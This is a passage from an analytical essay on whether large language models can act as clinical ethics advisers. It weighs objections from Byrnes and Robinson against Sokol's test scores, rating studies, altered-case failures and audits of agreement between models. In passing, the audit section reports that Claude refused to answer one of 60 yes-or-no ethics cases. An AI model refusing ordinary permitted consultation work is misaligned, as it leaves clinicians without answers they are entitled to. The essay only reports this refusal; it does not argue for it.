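Ferrario and Biller-Andorno warn against treating an LLM as the expert whom a clinical team consults, but the ethicist Daniel Sokol has since recommended ChatGPT to clinicians. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, give two other reasons for caution, neither of which depends on a definition of expertise. They mainly criticise software built for ethics consultation. Developers would train it on cases that ethicists had labelled as permissible or problematic, and clinicians would enter a new case and get a recommendation.

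Byrnes and Robinson are concerned about transparency because clinicians must be able to explain a decision to patients, families and colleagues. They describe a case based on one author's own work. A 17-year-old with HIV had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life and began to refuse them in hospital. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing him distressed the nurses. The ethicist pointed out that forcing a single life-saving dose can be justified, but here the staff would have to use force twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. The nurses could explain this reasoning to his family. A program's output might have been only that autonomy outweighed beneficence, which Byrnes and Robinson compare to saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

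An LLM could supply the reasons missing from another program's recommendation, but Byrnes and Robinson reply that these would be rationalisations. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can get to the golf course, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. The LLM's reasons, likewise, would not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

This reply is less damaging than it looks, because the boy's family mainly want to know whether the decision is right, and a good reason helps them judge that, wherever it comes from. If an LLM had pointed out that the staff would have to use force twice a day, the nurses could have confirmed this and passed it on. A bigger problem is that an LLM can argue for either side. ChatGPT gave Rahimzadeh and colleagues four objections to respecting the woman's refusal and four to overriding it. Reasons produced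 this easily are poor evidence that a recommendation is correct, so someone still has to weigh them.

If clinicians are free to ignore the program, Byrnes and Robinson expect them to follow it only when they already agree with it, which makes it pointless. If clinicians have to follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. A hospital could employ ethicists to check the program, but then it would lose the savings that made the program attractive.

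Clinicians can also ignore a human ethicist, so Byrnes and Robinson have to explain why the same dilemma doesn't arise with ethicists. They answer that an ethicist gives reasons, responds to objections and learns about the case by talking to the staff, so the decision is shared. An LLM can do some of this, and a good argument from one might well change a clinician's mind, which weakens the claim that optional advice is pointless. But an LLM's information about the boy still depends largely on what the staff type in. If they leave out something important because they haven't noticed that it matters, an ethicist who visits the ward is more likely to find it.

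## Do newer models' results on medical ethics cases weaken the argument?

The best results for LLMs come from Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister who runs a remedial ethics course for clinicians. Sokol and a psychologist wrote a test of 22 real-life situations in which a doctor has to decide how truthful to be. Test-takers pick the best and worst response to each, for a maximum of 44 points. Six professors of medical ethics, all also doctors, decided the correct answers. In May 2025 Sokol gave the test to OpenAI's o3, and in a post for BMJ he compared its score with those of people who had taken it earlier.

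| Who took the honesty test | Score out of 44 |
|---|---|
| 19 medico-legal advisers and paralegals, July 2023 | Median 40, mean 39.4 |
| 139 fourth-year medical students, November 2023 | Median 41, mean 39.8 |
| Hundreds of clinicians on the remedial course | Mostly 39 to 42 |
| o3, May 2025 | 43 |

Sokol concluded that ChatGPT is "a credible ethics adviser", though he still recommends a human second opinion on important matters.

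Sokol's second test has 11 scenarios about professional boundaries, from inappropriate comments in the operating theatre to sexual relationships with patients. Four professors set the answers. In *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*, Sokol reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 22 out of 22 on 4 January 2026. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21, losing a point for an option that unfairly criticised a patient. In lectures to clinicians, Sokol now recommends ChatGPT as one source of help, alongside colleagues, ethics committees and the British Medical Association's ethics hotline.

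These scores are hard to dismiss. Sokol doesn't publish the scenarios, so the models probably hadn't seen the answers in training, and the people who set the answers were experts by most standards. In one of Sokol's examples, a doctor has to decide whether to accept an expensive gift from a junior colleague. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about this will probably get sound advice.

### What Sokol's tests leave out

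Both tests are short, and o3 beat the median student by only two points. The tests also supply the possible responses, which a doctor on a ward has to think of. Fixed options can distort the results too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes experiments in which just relabelling the options changed the moral preferences of some older models.

More importantly, Sokol removes cases on which the professors disagree. In one example from the boundaries test, a doctor has let slip to a relative that he is treating a celebrity. All four professors thought the best response was to say nothing more. For the worst response, two chose revealing the name, one chose revealing the name and the illness, and one chose asking the patient for permission. Sokol dropped the scenario, but when he tried it on ChatGPT 5.2, the model chose revealing the name and the illness as the worst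 response. That choice is easy to defend, since this response gives away the most, but the model's answer contained no hint that experts might disagree.

Removing such cases makes the scoring fair, but it also leaves out much of the work ethics consultants do. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. A test limited to what they agree on can show that a model knows the settled part of the subject.

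The clinicians on the remedial course scored about as well as the students, perhaps partly because the course had helped them. But if people who need remedial teaching can score 41 out of 44, the test measures whether someone can recognise the right response, and a high score is weak evidence of the character traits that Ferrario and Biller-Andorno expect of an expert.

### Ratings of moral advice

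Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the raters saw no significant difference in nuance, which Balas and colleagues' panel had found lacking in GPT-4.

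Ratings like these show that readers find the advice acceptable, which matters because people ignore advice they can't accept. But the ratings don't establish that the advice is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly met this objection by including academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all published after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4. The 11 experts who compared GPT-4's advice directly with Appiah's preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 75%. It suggests only that GPT-4's advice was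 not obviously worse than Appiah's.

Ratings also depend on more than the quality of the advice. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53% of people preferred the human's advice when labels showed who had written it, and 46% did without labels. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with a moral justification if they believed a human had written it, whoever the real author was. The title of *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to an earlier rating study, suggests that style can work in the model's favour.

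### Familiar cases with altered details

Denny, the ski instructor who memorised the physiology answers, would get a question wrong if an examiner changed one detail that reversed the correct answer. Shelly Soffer and colleagues ran a similar test on several commercial LLMs. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of them work, announced the results in July 2025.

One of their cases was an old puzzle in which a boy and his father are in an accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers rewrote the puzzle to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. In another standard case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version the parents had already consented, but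 many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

The transfusion mistake supports Ferrario and Biller-Andorno's argument more directly than a low test score would. A consultant who had understood the case would have seen that there was nothing left to override. Missing this is the kind of failure we would expect if LLMs reproduce the usual answer without following the reasons for it.

It is limited as evidence, though, because "some" and "many" are not error rates, and people also skim stories they think they know. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) names ChatGPT-o1, a 2024 model, as one of those with these blind spots. A newer model might well notice the change.

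### Do different models give the same advice?

In their October 2026 audit, Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared their five models with one another: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Claude refused to answer one of the 60 yes-or-no cases. On the other 59, pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average. Because the models often answered no, they would agree about 53% of the time by chance. The usual correction, Fleiss's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.55, which counts as moderate agreement.

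At least one model disagreed with the others on 27 of the 59 cases. In 13 of these, Llama-3-8B alone differed from the other four. The four larger models disagreed among themselves on the remaining 14, about a quarter of all the cases. So a clinician who switched from one leading model to another could quite easily get the opposite advice. The clinician would have had little warning from the models' stated confidence, which had a median between 0.75 (Claude) and 0.95 (Gemini) on a scale from 0 to 1.

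The audit doesn't measure whether any answer was correct, because the researchers set no correct answers. Human ethicists would probably have disagreed on some of its cases too. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, a study of older models, physicians agreed with one another on 55.9% of ethics questions and the models agreed with one another on 76.8%.

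Agreement between models would not prove them right either. *ClinEdge* (2026) describes a test of seven AI systems on difficult clinical cases about diagnosis and treatment rather than ethics. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so asking a second LLM is a poor substitute for asking a colleague.

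Newer models seem to be more consistent with themselves. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers gave 50 cases involving conflicts of values to US physicians and, in January 2026, to 12 models. They also report that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached near-perfect agreement, apparently across repeated runs, on 46 of the cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. The majority recommendation changed on six cases, presumably between the two versions. If so, a hospital that updated its software could get different advice about the same patient.

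### When a model's values differ from people's

Some differences between models and people are not clearly mistakes. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney. One of them has drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But most people gave the treatment to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. If anything, the models tended to choose at random more often when they were allowed to reason for longer.

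A doctor could reasonably side with the models, since a hospital that ranked patients by their past drinking would be punishing them for it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports a related tendency to favour distributing resources equally over benefiting the patient. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether this fits good clinical ethics, and they plan to have ethicists judge the same cases.

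### Moral performance and moral competence

A 2026 paper in *Nature* makes a distinction that helps to sort these results. Joshua May, a philosopher who wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, explains in UAB Reporter (2026) that moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

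Suppose two models both advise accepting the woman's refusal of amputation. One does so because the notes show she understands the consequences, and the other because discussions of such refusals usually end that way. Their performance on this case is the same. If the notes instead show that she is delirious and thinks the surgeons want to sell her foot, only the competent model changes its advice. May and his co-authors therefore want tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details separately, using questions the models haven't seen.

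Most existing tests make this hard to see. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar identify the main problem as test cases that come with the morally relevant features already picked out. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate LLMs on ethics, including Balas and colleagues', and found only one that made models extract those features from raw information. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. When a vignette begins "A competent patient refuses amputation", the model doesn't have to assess competence, which is one of a consultant's hardest jobs. Half of the cases in Mitsuyama and colleagues' audit were no longer than 18 words, which leaves little room for irrelevant details.

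Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much difference this makes. They gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 two sets of 12 everyday moral problems, and had members of the public compare the models' answers with those of people who were not philosophers. The first set came from published research. For the second, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones.

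They then estimated a score, *b*, for each model, with the human answers fixed at 0, so that a model's chance of beating the human answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*)). For identifying what mattered morally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 on the published problems, which gives it about a 53% chance of winning, and −0.35 on the new ones, or about 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people on the new problems. GPT-4o and o1 lost the lead they had on the published problems but did not fall significantly behind.

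This is good evidence that tidy vignettes make LLMs look better than they are. It is weaker evidence that people are better at the task, because the researchers compared the models with the best human answer to each problem, not a typical one. Professional philosophers also did no better than the public, which might mean that they had no special skill here or that the raters couldn't recognise it.

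| Result | Models | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sokol's boundaries test | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 | Reliability, where experts agree and the options are given |
| Ratings by Dillion and colleagues and Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4 | Neither reliability nor understanding: they measure how advice strikes readers |
| Altered cases described by Mount Sinai | Several, including o1 | Both, because the changed detail should have changed the answer |
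| Mitsuyama and colleagues' audit | GPT-5 and four others | Reliability, but only as consistency |
| Kidney allocation by Hosseini and colleagues | 12 models in five families | Neither, unless the public's view is the correct one |
| Buried details in Kilov and colleagues' new scenarios | Six, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Understanding, as the ability to notice what matters |

The good reliability scores in the table come from the newest models, while the worst evidence about understanding comes from older ones, so together they don't show that today's LLMs give correct answers without understanding them. Showing that would require giving the same models both kinds of test.

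### Could a perfect score refute the definition?

Even if a model got full marks on every test Sokol can devise, that would not refute Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, because a score measures only correct answers and their definition of an expert requires more than that.

Doctors qualify partly by passing exams, but a good score is weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a person. We know roughly how people arrive at their answers. No student can memorise every published discussion of consent, so a student who does well on new questions has probably understood something. An LLM is trained on far more text than anyone could read, so it may have seen similar cases discussed. Its score is still some evidence of understanding, and that evidence gets stronger as the cases get less familiar. If a model reliably noticed altered details, found the important facts in a messy record and asked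 for the missing ones, it would be increasingly hard to explain its success without crediting it with some understanding.

If such results could count against Ferrario and Biller-Andorno's conclusion, it could go out of date. May takes this view of moral competence. He doesn't think current systems have it, but says "future AI systems might". If no performance could count, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno's definition becomes much less useful to a clinician. It puts ChatGPT 5.2 in the same category as ChatGPT-3.5, which got two in five of Chen and colleagues' questions wrong. A doctor deciding whether to ask an LLM about a former patient's invitation to a drink needs to know how often it gets such questions wrong, and she can't learn that from the definition.
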